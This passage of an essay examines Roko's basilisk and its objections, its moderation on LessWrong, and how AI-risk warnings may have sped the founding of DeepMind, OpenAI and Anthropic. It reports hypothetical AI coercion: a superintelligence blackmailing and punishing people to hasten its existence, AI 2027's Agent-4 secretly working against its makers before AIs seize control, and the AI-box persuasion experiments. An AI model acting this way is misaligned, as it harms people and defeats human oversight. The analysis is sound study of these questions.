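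Roko applied this to the AI that Yudkowsky hoped someone would build. Its goal would be "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further.

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence with this goal.
2. The AI would prefer to have existed sooner, since people die every day whom it could have saved.
3. It reasons like the second Bob, so it treats its policy towards people in the past as something that could have influenced them.
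4. It therefore adopts a policy of punishing those who knew about existential risks but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them.
5. People who foresee this policy give more, which makes a good outcome more likely.
6. The policy can only influence people who foresee it, so the AI has a reason to punish them and no reason to punish anyone else.

The last step makes the argument a supposed hazard to its readers. It also means that the AI would torment the less generous of those who had tried to help, while people who had ignored AI risk would enjoy a pleasant future. Roko admitted that this would be unjust but called it "oh-so-very utilitarian".

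Many of the victims would be dead before the AI existed, so it would have to punish simulations of them. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an account hostile to the forum, points out that this threatens only people who believe a simulation of them would be them. Roko also offered his readers an escape, based on the theory that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A person could buy a lottery ticket and resolve to donate any winnings to AI research. The ticket would win in some branch, and the donation made there would count as payment.

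### An argument against building the AI

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. He was criticising Yudkowsky's plan, and in the comments he asked for a different goal that would not let the AI threaten people trying to reduce existential risk. When another user objected that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks rather than more donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

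Popular accounts often report the reverse, that Roko urged people to help build the AI or fund its developers. RationalWiki introduces the argument as a futurist version of Pascal's wager suggesting that people should fund such projects, but later in the article it quotes Roko's request for a different goal. LessWrong attributes the confusion to editors who struggled to follow his reasoning.

The correct version also reveals a weakness in the threat, which is that its victims may be able to prevent the blackmailer from ever existing. A reader who believed every step of the argument could donate, but could also try to stop the project, as Roko did. If enough readers chose to stop it, an AI that wanted to exist sooner would be better off without the policy.

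### Objections to the threat

Another invented formula shows what the blackmail requires. Let G be what the AI gains if a person helps, and C the cost of punishing somebody who does not. Let a be the chance that the person helps if the AI's policy is to punish, and b the chance if it is not. The policy is worth having only if

G(a − b) > C(1 − a)

If G is 100, C is 1, and the policy raises the chance of help from 20 to 30 per cent, the AI has an expected gain of 10 and an expected loss of 0.7. If the chance is 20 per cent with or without the policy, the AI gains nothing and has an expected loss of 0.8.

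Forum users objected at the time that an AI, once it existed, would waste resources by torturing people for past decisions. Under causal decision theory, this objection is decisive. Yudkowsky thought it weaker than it looks, because most reasons for rejecting mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma are also reasons for doubting the objection. But he noted that the AI would do best if people believed its threat and it never carried it out, which is the same temptation as defecting against a partner who cooperates. A person would need very detailed knowledge of the AI to rule out a bluff.

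Nobody has that knowledge. Alice could read Bob's code, while a reader of Roko's post could only imagine what a superintelligence might be like. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to be open to this kind of blackmail, even if they were trying to be. If readers imagine the same AI regardless of what the real one will do, then a equals b and punishment is pointless. The AI's ability to predict people perfectly does not make the threat work, because people also have to predict the AI.

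This objection does not quite defeat the argument. Somebody might work out by general reasoning what almost any superintelligence would do, which would make *a* slightly larger than *b*. Punishing one person might take a superintelligence very little effort, so a slight difference could be enough. For the argument to work, someone would have to show that this kind of reasoning is reliable.

A person can also make a and b equal by refusing to respond to threats. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky recommended accepting beneficial bargains with distant agents and ignoring all blackmail. He later described a similar policy for a game in which two people must agree how to divide $10 or both get nothing. If the other player demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so the other player would have done better to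 ask for half. According to LessWrong, nobody has proved in general that an ideal reasoner would resist blackmail, or shown that reasoners of Yudkowsky's kind would give in to it. A frightened person might fail to follow the policy but would still lack the knowledge that the blackmail requires.

Yudkowsky also thought there was about zero probability that a friendly AI would torture people for failing to help create it, since torture and blackmail conflict with ordinary human values. He said that if he had expected a design to do this, he would have built a different AI. This answers Roko's version of the argument but doesn't rule out such torture by an AI with worse values. That AI would, however, have less reason to care about the lives lost through delay.

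Finally, other possible AIs might make the opposite demand. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and critics replied that a different god might punish those who believe for that reason. Likewise, an AI that punishes people for failing to help it is possible, but so is one that punishes people for giving in to threats. A 2014 *xkcd* comic joked about this with a caption in which somebody is building an AI to torment everyone who failed to make fun of people worried about the basilisk (explain xkcd, *1450*). According to RationalWiki, Roko accepted the comparison with Pascal in 2020. The anthropologist Beth Singler traces the thought experiment's debt to older religious arguments in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018).

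Opposite demands cancel out only if they are about equally likely. During the original discussion, a commenter said that even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI. Roko answered that 10<sup>50</sup> lives were at stake. With stakes that large, even a tiny difference in probability between two AIs with opposite demands would decide what a person should do. This is Pascal's mugging again, so the objection from opposite demands needs one of the remedies for it. The objection from lack of knowledge needs no such remedy, because it removes the AI's reason to punish anyone, however severe the punishment.

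### What certainty about superintelligence would change

Someone certain that superintelligence is coming would lose only one reason not to worry, the hope that no AI will ever exist to carry out the threat. The other objections would still apply. People today would still know too little about the AI, could still ignore blackmail, and would still not know which of many possible AIs to obey. The AI would still do better by bluffing. Certainty about superintelligence also does not settle whether causal decision theory is correct.

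The table below lists the premises, with invented credences for everything except superintelligence itself. Each figure assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Illustrative credence |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | p |
| It wants to have existed sooner, and its values allow torture | 5% |
| It reasons as if a later policy could influence an earlier choice | 30% |
| A reader today can predict its policy well enough to give it a reason to punish | 0.1% |
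| It does better by carrying out the threat than by bluffing | 10% |
| It can punish the reader, or a copy whose suffering is the reader's own | 20% |

The last five figures multiply to three in ten million, which is the probability of the whole threat for somebody certain of superintelligence. For somebody who puts p at 5 per cent, it is 1.5 in a hundred million. Certainty therefore raises the probability twentyfold, but it remains extremely small. If p is zero there is no threat, so taking the threat seriously requires some belief in superintelligence, but that belief is far from sufficient.

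Months after the deletion, Roko himself put the probability of harm much higher, at something like one in 500. A believer would reach that figure by giving each of the last five premises a probability of about 29 per cent, which might seem modest for any one of them. Most of the disagreement therefore concerns how well a person can predict a superintelligence. Raising only the probability assigned to accurate prediction, from 0.1 to 10 per cent, makes the threat a hundred times more likely.

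Multiplying probabilities like this can also mislead, because almost any claim looks improbable if a critic divides it into enough steps and treats each as a separate condition. RationalWiki lists about a dozen conditions, some of which overlap, and concludes that the more convincing a story is, the less likely it is. That conclusion is too strong, since extra details make a story less probable, but an argument can also be convincing because it gives good reasons.

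### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied in the comments, calling Roko an idiot and telling readers in capital letters not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive to carry out their threats. He said he was banning the post because it could cause nightmares and could give distant superintelligences a reason to follow through on blackmail. He doubted that anyone careless enough to think about such blackmailers knew the necessary details, and he wasn't sure that he did himself.

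Within four hours he deleted the post and its comments. He left a notice saying the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Such harm would justify removing the post even if everything in it was false. Moderators kept deleting discussion of the subject for years. Many of the deleted comments were refutations, so people worried about the argument lost access to the best answers.

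In December 2010 one user tried to blackmail the moderators, but Yudkowsky did not give in. The user had said that every time he saw them censor a post, he would send right-wing bloggers emails that might encourage harmful regulation, to make a global catastrophe slightly more likely.

The ban also made it harder to judge the danger. One member refused to read the argument, and the secrecy left him with little other evidence, so he tried to estimate the risk from the reactions of people who had read it. He counted Yudkowsky, Roko and another user as evidence of danger, and a fourth person, who was unconcerned, as evidence against it. But Roko had talked to Yudkowsky before changing his mind, so their opinions were not independent.

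### How the ban spread the argument

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor described the affair on RationalWiki and claimed that people on the forum believed in the threat. The description grew into a separate article, which remained the main source on the subject for several years because LessWrong's members could not discuss it on their own forum. In 2014 *Slate* published "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and an *xkcd* cartoon on the subject followed that November. According to LessWrong, none of the outlets claiming its users took the argument seriously had offered any evidence beyond the moderation itself. The forum lifted the ban in October 2015.

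The ban drew attention to the argument, just as the attempt to suppress *Spycatcher* had drawn attention to that book. People call this the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the picture widely known. The ban soon became part of the argument's appeal. An article on the popular science site IFLScience advertised it as a banned thought experiment that readers might regret reading about.

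Users discussing the cartoon in *Todays xkcd*, a 2014 thread on the forum, mostly blamed Yudkowsky for the publicity. One argued that he had no right to complain if people learned about the argument from RationalWiki, since he had kept them from learning about it anywhere better. Another suggested selling plush basilisks to raise money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, so that people could laugh at the affair.

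The ban probably caused much of the publicity. Even RationalWiki, a harsh critic, says that LessWrong users often posted silly extensions of local ideas, which others almost always voted down and ignored. Roko's post might have disappeared in the same way. But an argument about eternal punishment by a machine is unusually easy to retell, and it might have spread without any help. Yudkowsky's outburst also gave outsiders more reason to think he believed in the threat than a silent deletion would have.

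*I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a critical blog post, uses both the basilisk and the ban against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's case doesn't depend on Roko's argument, but a reader who knows Yudkowsky mainly through this story may give his other warnings less weight.

### Yudkowsky's procedure for suspected hazards

Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had been foolish to shout at Roko and that the deletion was a huge mistake. He had never thought Roko's version was correct, but he feared that some unknown variant might work. He was shocked that somebody who believed he had found an idea that would cause AIs to torture people had immediately posted it on the internet.

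Eliezer Yudkowsky's policy was to keep suspected hazards off the internet without first deciding whether they were real. He argued that the probability that the basilisk was true did not matter, because people had nothing to gain from hearing about it. In the model of publication from the previous section, this means setting both benefits to zero. Any harm then justifies silence, however likely a person thinks superintelligence is.

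On this view, experts should not even explain why a particular hazard fails, in case someone finds a way to repair it. Yudkowsky somewhat reluctantly broke this rule in 2014 by explaining the problem of bluffing, but he said he was holding back other objections.

The weak point is the claim that nobody could benefit. Roko was pointing out what he saw as a flaw in a proposed design for superintelligence, which anybody planning to build it would want to know about. Discussion might also have helped researchers design AI systems that resist blackmail. People who had already read the post needed to hear why it was wrong. These benefits may have been small, but if they were greater than zero, the probability of harm matters again.

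The procedure also works much better before publication. If Roko had sent his argument privately to an expert who thought it dangerous, the expert could have asked him to say nothing, and very few people would have known about it. Once Roko had posted it on a public forum, Yudkowsky could only influence whether people read it alongside the objections.

His later account is believable, but outsiders had good reason to misread him at the time. In 2010 he wrote that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive" to do terrible things. The word "potentially" fits his later explanation, but few people would notice it in a long comment full of capital letters, and he refused for years to discuss the details.

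### Distress without a real threat

The argument frightened some people, whether or not the AI could ever hurt anybody. Roko reported that one person at Yudkowsky's institute had terrible nightmares about the idea. Distressed readers later wrote to the editors of RationalWiki for help because they could not discuss it on the forum. Roko wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas", and blamed them for giving him the tools to do himself so much harm.

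These reports show that the distress existed but not how common it was. A 2016 survey of people connected with the forum gives a rough idea. About 79 per cent of respondents had felt no anxiety about the basilisk, 9 per cent had felt some, and another 12 per cent had felt some but said they worried about everything. Ninety-three people, about 6 per cent, had worried about it for a day or more, and eight of them for more than a month. Only 5 per cent thought the argument was correct, and a tenth of those also said they did not know what it was. Respondents chose to take part, and the survey may have missed people whom the idea had driven away from the forum.

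In the publication model, this distress is a harm whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, but it depends on belief. Someone who considers superintelligence impossible, or who does not think a simulation of them could be them, has little to fear from the post. The people most likely to suffer were therefore the forum's members, who had already accepted many of the premises. Some were frightened even though they knew the argument was bad.

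Distress and a real threat also call for different responses. Silence would make sense if thinking about the AI exposed people to punishment, because discussing the objections might make things worse. But if the only harm is fear, people need to hear the objections, talk to somebody sensible and perhaps see a therapist. RationalWiki offered this kind of advice, while the ban made it harder to find on the forum. A short warning above the post, with the main objections below it, would probably have helped frightened readers more than the ban.

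### Why famous failures are a biased sample

People hear about a suppressed idea only if the suppression fails, so the cases they know of can't show that suppression always backfires. Suppose that moderators delete 100 dangerous posts, of which 95 disappear quietly and five cause a scandal. The public will know only of the five failures and may conclude that deletion never works, even though it worked in the other 95 cases.

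Moderators often remove content quietly. On Reddit, they can remove a comment without notifying its author, who still sees it in place. Reddit's technology forum automatically removed posts about the carmaker Tesla for a long time, and this is known only because users eventually noticed.

LessWrong warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident. The basilisk affair suggests what makes suppression more likely to fail, but not how often it fails. Yudkowsky acted after people had already read the post. He publicly called it dangerous, insulted its author and banned the replies that would have made it look less impressive. His audience also enjoyed difficult arguments and disliked censorship.

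Not all of the missing cases are evidence for suppression. Moderators may also have quietly deleted useful ideas, or harmless ones that would have attracted no interest, and outsiders never hear about those either. Only the moderators could count the quiet deletions, and even they could not know how many had prevented harm.

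## Warnings about superintelligence that may have sped up the race to build it

Other people who, like Roko, wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe may have helped start the companies now trying to build superintelligence. In February 2023, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", referring to artificial general intelligence. According to the post, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced, Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind find funding when few people took AGI seriously, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

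Altman had a motive for saying this, since Yudkowsky had been accusing companies like his of endangering everyone. Smoking Robot read the post as a retort. In a follow-up, Altman suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for his contribution. But other evidence supports parts of the story, and some of it dates from years before the argument over blame.

### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

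Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had already written a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. That summer he and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, which the investor Peter Thiel supported.

Alton writes in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to Thiel. According to Business Insider, citing *The New York Times*, Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and won him over by talking about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant funding.

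Hassabis said he had spent a year preparing for that meeting, and someone that determined would probably have reached Thiel or another investor without Yudkowsky's help. The Summit also attracted both people who looked forward to the singularity and people who feared it, so it is hard to say how much the investment owed to warnings.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, also invested in DeepMind, but less than some accounts suggest. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said he had missed the first round and that his fund ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

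Early investment in DeepMind mattered most for a short period. A book review of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, reports that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because it was contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and mainstream for him. Google bought the company in 2014. If Yudkowsky's introduction sped DeepMind up, it probably did so by at most a couple of years, since other investors were interested by then.

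### From Bostrom's book to OpenAI

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and that teams competing to be first would be tempted to neglect safety. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

In early 2015 Altman, then running the start-up investor Y Combinator, published two essays about machine intelligence on his blog. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and said Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the topic. He also mentioned the "AI in a box" experiments, in which Yudkowsky had played an AI trying to talk its keeper into releasing it.

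Altman asked governments to regulate the technology. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and beyond a certain point they might have to work only on computers cut off from any network. He wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happened with the first superhuman system would matter so much. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and especially Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

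On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. By June Altman was planning the new laboratory in detail, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He had publicly asked for restraint that spring and had a letter about regulation in preparation, but he suggested waiting to release it until the laboratory was under way.

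OpenAI launched in December 2015. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be really bad news. When a journalist asked about his fears in April 2016, he replied that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why he and his co-founders had created OpenAI.

Musk gave a more colourful account in court in 2026, when he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI wouldn't exist if Google co-founder Larry Page had not called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI. Fortune (2026) also traces the company to weeks of conversation between Musk and Altman about their fears. OpenAI's lawyer implied that Musk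 tended to worry more about safety when someone else was in charge.

Testimony in a lawsuit eleven years after the event is weak evidence of motive. The founders' private emails from the time are better evidence, and they show that fear of AI in the wrong hands was a real reason for starting the company. But they don't rule out ambition, since someone who wanted to control AI could have written many of the same messages as someone who wanted to protect people from it. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares and absolute control of a planned for-profit company in 2017.

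Altman's essays and emails therefore support part of what he said in 2023, since they show that warnings influenced the founding of OpenAI and that he knew Yudkowsky's work. But Bostrom's book and Google's lead seem to have influenced him more in 2015 than Yudkowsky did.

### Why a believer might start a company

Someone who warns about superintelligence asks readers to believe that it is possible, may be near, and will be decisive for whoever builds it. A company raising money would want its investors to believe the same. At the 2026 trial, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, testified that the winner-take-all struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. He also testified that whichever company developed AGI first "would have a very big advantage" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). The prospect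 of that advantage gives each company a reason to hurry, even though the threat Russell described is a reason for all of them to slow down together.

Whether a frightened reader starts a company depends on several other beliefs. Another invented formula shows how they combine. A founder who cares only about a good outcome for humanity should go ahead if

p[w(T − R) − d − s(1 − R)] > c

Here p is the founder's credence that superintelligence will come unless people hold back. The new company has a chance w of building it first. T is the chance that things go well if it does, and R is the chance that they go well if a rival builds it first. The extra competition reduces the chance of a good outcome by d. The chance that everyone would hold back if the founder did is s, and that counts as a good outcome. The cost of the venture, in the same units, is c.

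Suppose the founder gives the new company an 80 per cent chance of making superintelligence go well, and its rivals 50 per cent. The new company has a 30 per cent chance of winning the race, but its entry makes everyone hurry, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by three percentage points whoever wins. If there is no hope of restraint, starting the company raises the overall chance of a good outcome by six points. With c at one point, a founder should go ahead if p is above about 17 per cent. A founder who puts p at 5 per cent should stay out, because the gain is too unlikely to justify the trouble.

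Now suppose there is a 12 per cent chance that everyone would hold back. The expected gain falls to zero, and even certainty that superintelligence is coming would not justify starting the company. Altman's "almost definitely not" was an estimate of s, and his whole plan depended on it. A warning is therefore most likely to speed up the race when it convinces people that superintelligence is coming but leaves them thinking nobody can stop it. Writers can reduce this harm by explaining how restraint might work, if they have a credible explanation.

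The founder must also believe the new company is safer than its rivals. If T equals R, winning gains nothing, and the extra haste makes matters worse. People tend to trust their own intentions more than other people's, so two founders can each enter the race to protect the world from the other.

### How one company led to another

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, after disagreements over OpenAI's direction and safety. Their reasoning resembled Altman's in 2015. Anthropic describes its strategy as "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave that position to others. The forum user kouteiheika, who quoted this passage with some scorn, thought the greater danger was that the rich and powerful would keep the technology to themselves.

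Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause developing more powerful systems. According to OpenAI's chronology, he started his own AI company, xAI, that same month. The judge in his lawsuit remarked that he was creating a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

A founder who counts only the haste that one new company causes will miss this effect. In the example, if the company provokes two more people to start companies, and each company adds three points of haste, the gain disappears. Altman could hardly have known in 2015 which rivals would come out of OpenAI, but he could have expected some, since he was starting a rival himself in response to Google.

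Anthropic answers that a careful company can make the others more careful. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), a summary of another outlet's article. There is some evidence for this effect. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published comparable policies within a year. In the formula, more careful competitors raise R, so things are more likely to go well even if Anthropic loses.

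But imitation can also lower standards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if other developers did not. It argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now says it will keep pace even when a release might be unsafe, and promises caution only if it is in the lead. Anthropic's argument is the one Altman made to Musk eleven years earlier, again with s close to zero, and it gives rivals who read it another reason to set their own s to zero.

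### What would have happened without the warnings

Companies whose leaders dismissed the warnings were also spending heavily on AI. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook, called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016 and thought disease and violence were much more likely causes of disaster. Yet Facebook was competing with OpenAI for researchers. According to OpenAI emails from that February, one Facebook employee was paid $800,000 a year, and Facebook's AI laboratory had made a verbal offer of about $1.25 million. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI hoped to recruit, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares. Musk had wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment to OpenAI because he thought a much smaller figure would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending.

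These companies had commercial reasons to invest, so there would have been an AI industry even if the warnings had never been written. Since 2012, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had made rapid progress in recognising images and speech. A business that expects to profit from such systems has a negative c in the formula, so it will go ahead even if p is zero. In July 2017 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, estimated that one of Google's AI groups had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600.

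AI might have developed more slowly without the warnings, though. In the same message, Sutskever argued that bigger computers were the key to progress, and said that with enough money OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". People who expected AGI were more willing than others to pay for very large experiments. The review of *The Infinity Machine* says that DeepMind underestimated the value of scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while. OpenAI did not make that mistake, and its release of ChatGPT in 2022 drew other companies into a much faster commercial race. This is the best evidence that the warnings sped up AI development, because a company founded in response to them was the first to make the crucial bet on scale.

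Fear of superintelligence also helped OpenAI recruit researchers. In his draft of the launch announcement, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, and hoped that the best researchers would care more about the company's goal and structure. He told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing massive counteroffers, and proposed raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He reported that the staff felt great and believed that they, unlike DeepMind, were doing the right thing. Without a mission to protect humanity, some of them might have stayed at Google. They would still have worked on AI, but OpenAI might have failed.

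The warnings probably changed who led the field and when some advances came, but they are unlikely to have determined whether anyone would build advanced AI. Nobody can observe how the 2010s would have gone without Bostrom's book, so an estimate of the acceleration in years would be little more than a guess.

The same warnings also created the field of AI safety. Musk gave $10 million for safety research in 2015. Amodei and others listed practical safety problems the following year, and many researchers entered the field after reading Bostrom or Yudkowsky. This growth might outweigh the harm of a faster race. Suppose that without the warnings, superintelligence would have taken 20 years to arrive, with 100 people working on safety. With the warnings, it takes 17 years, but 1,000 people work on safety. The total rises from 2,000 person-years of safety work to 17,000. These numbers are invented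 too, and they overstate the benefit of the warnings if safety research needs time, or access to advanced systems, more than it needs people.

Safety research can itself speed up the race. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published a way to train an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They hoped it would help developers give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which answered questions politely and attracted 100 million users within months. This work therefore counts as both a benefit and a harm of the warnings.

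### *AI 2027* and competition with China

By 2025 AI companies no longer needed warnings to persuade them to race, but governments were starting to take an interest. That April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain that uses AI agents to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models in early 2027. By the autumn OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does research far faster than people can and is secretly working against them. Employees find evidence of this, and a memo leaks to the press. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, knowing that a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind.

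AI 2027 has two endings. In the first, the committee keeps using Agent-4. AI systems gain control of the economy and the armed forces, largely because the United States and China each fear falling behind the other, and in 2030 the systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the second, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and builds more transparent models. The American government gives OpenBrain the use of its domestic rivals' computing power, so the company can slow down without losing the lead over China. Humanity survives, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

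An official could read "AI 2027" as a case for beating China. In the scenario, China is close behind and steals what it cannot build, and America keeps its lead in the ending where people survive. Vice-President JD Vance told the journalist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the United States might ever have to pause. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then be at the mercy of Chinese AI. He took the danger seriously but doubted that restraint would work, a combination that turns a warning into a reason to race.

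AI 2027 answers the concern that it could encourage a race through its first ending, "Race", in which the Americans die along with everyone else. The authors also wrote that they did not recommend the second ending as a plan, and that it was only their best guess at how people might muddle through with some luck. (They were similarly unworried that AI models might learn bad behaviour from the scenario.) The answer works for readers who accept that something like Agent-4 would turn on its makers. For a reader who believes the timetable but is almost certain that American AI will be obedient, the scenario is mostly about how quickly China could catch up.

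Vance's reply does not show that *AI 2027* gave him this worry, which American developers had long before. In July 2017 Musk sent his colleagues an article on China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Greg Brockman, another founder, replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project. The Chinese plan aimed to help farming, manufacturing, security and surveillance, so neither government needed a theory of superintelligence to compete. By October 2025 Amodei had also publicly supported American leadership in AI, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). *AI 2027* may have made an existing race seem more urgent to some officials, but there is little sign that it changed what they did.

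### Whether extinction warnings advertise the product

Some critics think that AI companies benefit directly from frightening people. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), communication professor Michael Serazio argues that companies with enormous valuations have to be selling an enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end humanity. He writes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He also points out that investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI after the open letter of March 2023 called for a pause.

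Serazio thinks a warning can be sincere, and even correct, and still help to sell the product. He does not accuse anyone of lying, which makes his claim more plausible than the cruder version, in which executives invent the danger. Because the warnings may be correct, his claim also gives readers no reason to think the danger is smaller.

His own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI suggests a limit to this argument. Their themes included efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. If companies thought warnings of extinction sold subscriptions, they would presumably use them in advertisements. If warnings work as marketing, they are more likely to work on investors, officials and potential employees, who care how powerful the technology may become. OpenAI's founders used their mission to recruit. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related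 complaint that Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". In her account, the selling point is the company's reputation for care, and the danger makes that reputation valuable.

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, about 100 of the 335 pages of its prospectus dealt with risks, according to Newsroom America. A few weeks earlier, the company's co-founder Jack Clark had told an audience of economists and bankers that the singularity had already begun. The sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, a record, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The warnings did not scare investors away, but the sale cannot show that they attracted anybody, because the company also had a product that people were paying for and American law requires a prospectus to disclose serious risks.

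*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the prospectus also told investors that Anthropic's position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It would be odd for a company to choose a warning purely for its sales value if the warning also angered the government. Many of the people who warn most loudly also have nothing to sell. Yudkowsky, for example, was writing about the danger long before there was an AI industry to promote.

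### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI "could concentrate power and escape human control" while racing to build it first. It also says Anthropic uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, even though it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation.

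The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, which had over 1,000 signatures within a week. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include Nate Soares, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, whose movement wants AI built as fast as possible. Another signatory, Geoff Ralston, had read drafts of Altman's 2015 essays, as had Amodei. A few signatories have commercial interests, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, and Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes openly available AI models.

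Anthropic openly warns about the technology it builds, and calls this a "calculated bet". It also changed its pledges openly, so critics can quote the new text. The disagreement is over whether the bet is reasonable. In terms of the formula, Anthropic thinks T is well above R, s is close to zero, and its example raises R. A signatory like Soares would reply that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, which puts both T and R near zero. Winning the race would then be worth almost nothing, and even a slim chance of restraint would be worth more.

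The charge about branding is harder to settle. A company would tell investors and recruits about its concern for safety whether it sincerely believed in its bet or was being cynical. Dropping the pledge to pause counts somewhat against Anthropic, because a promise matters most when it becomes hard to keep. But a company would also have dropped the pledge if it had come to believe that pausing alone would do harm.

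The signatories could agree on this text partly because it leaves open who, if anyone, should build superintelligence. If Anthropic shut down, Soares would still want its competitors to stop, while Verdon would want them to speed up.

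## MIRI's move from withholding research to public warning

In 2018, eight years before he signed the statement against Anthropic, Nate Soares worried that his colleagues' research might help somebody build a dangerous AI. He was then executive director of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That November, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results internal. Staff would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI gave its reasons in *2018 Update*, a long post under the name of Soares (2018).

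According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first AI research group to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, thought the move was useful, if only because other researchers could learn from its consequences. MIRI's policy was also a clearer test of secrecy than the ban on discussing Roko's basilisk, because MIRI was withholding work that outsiders had not yet seen.

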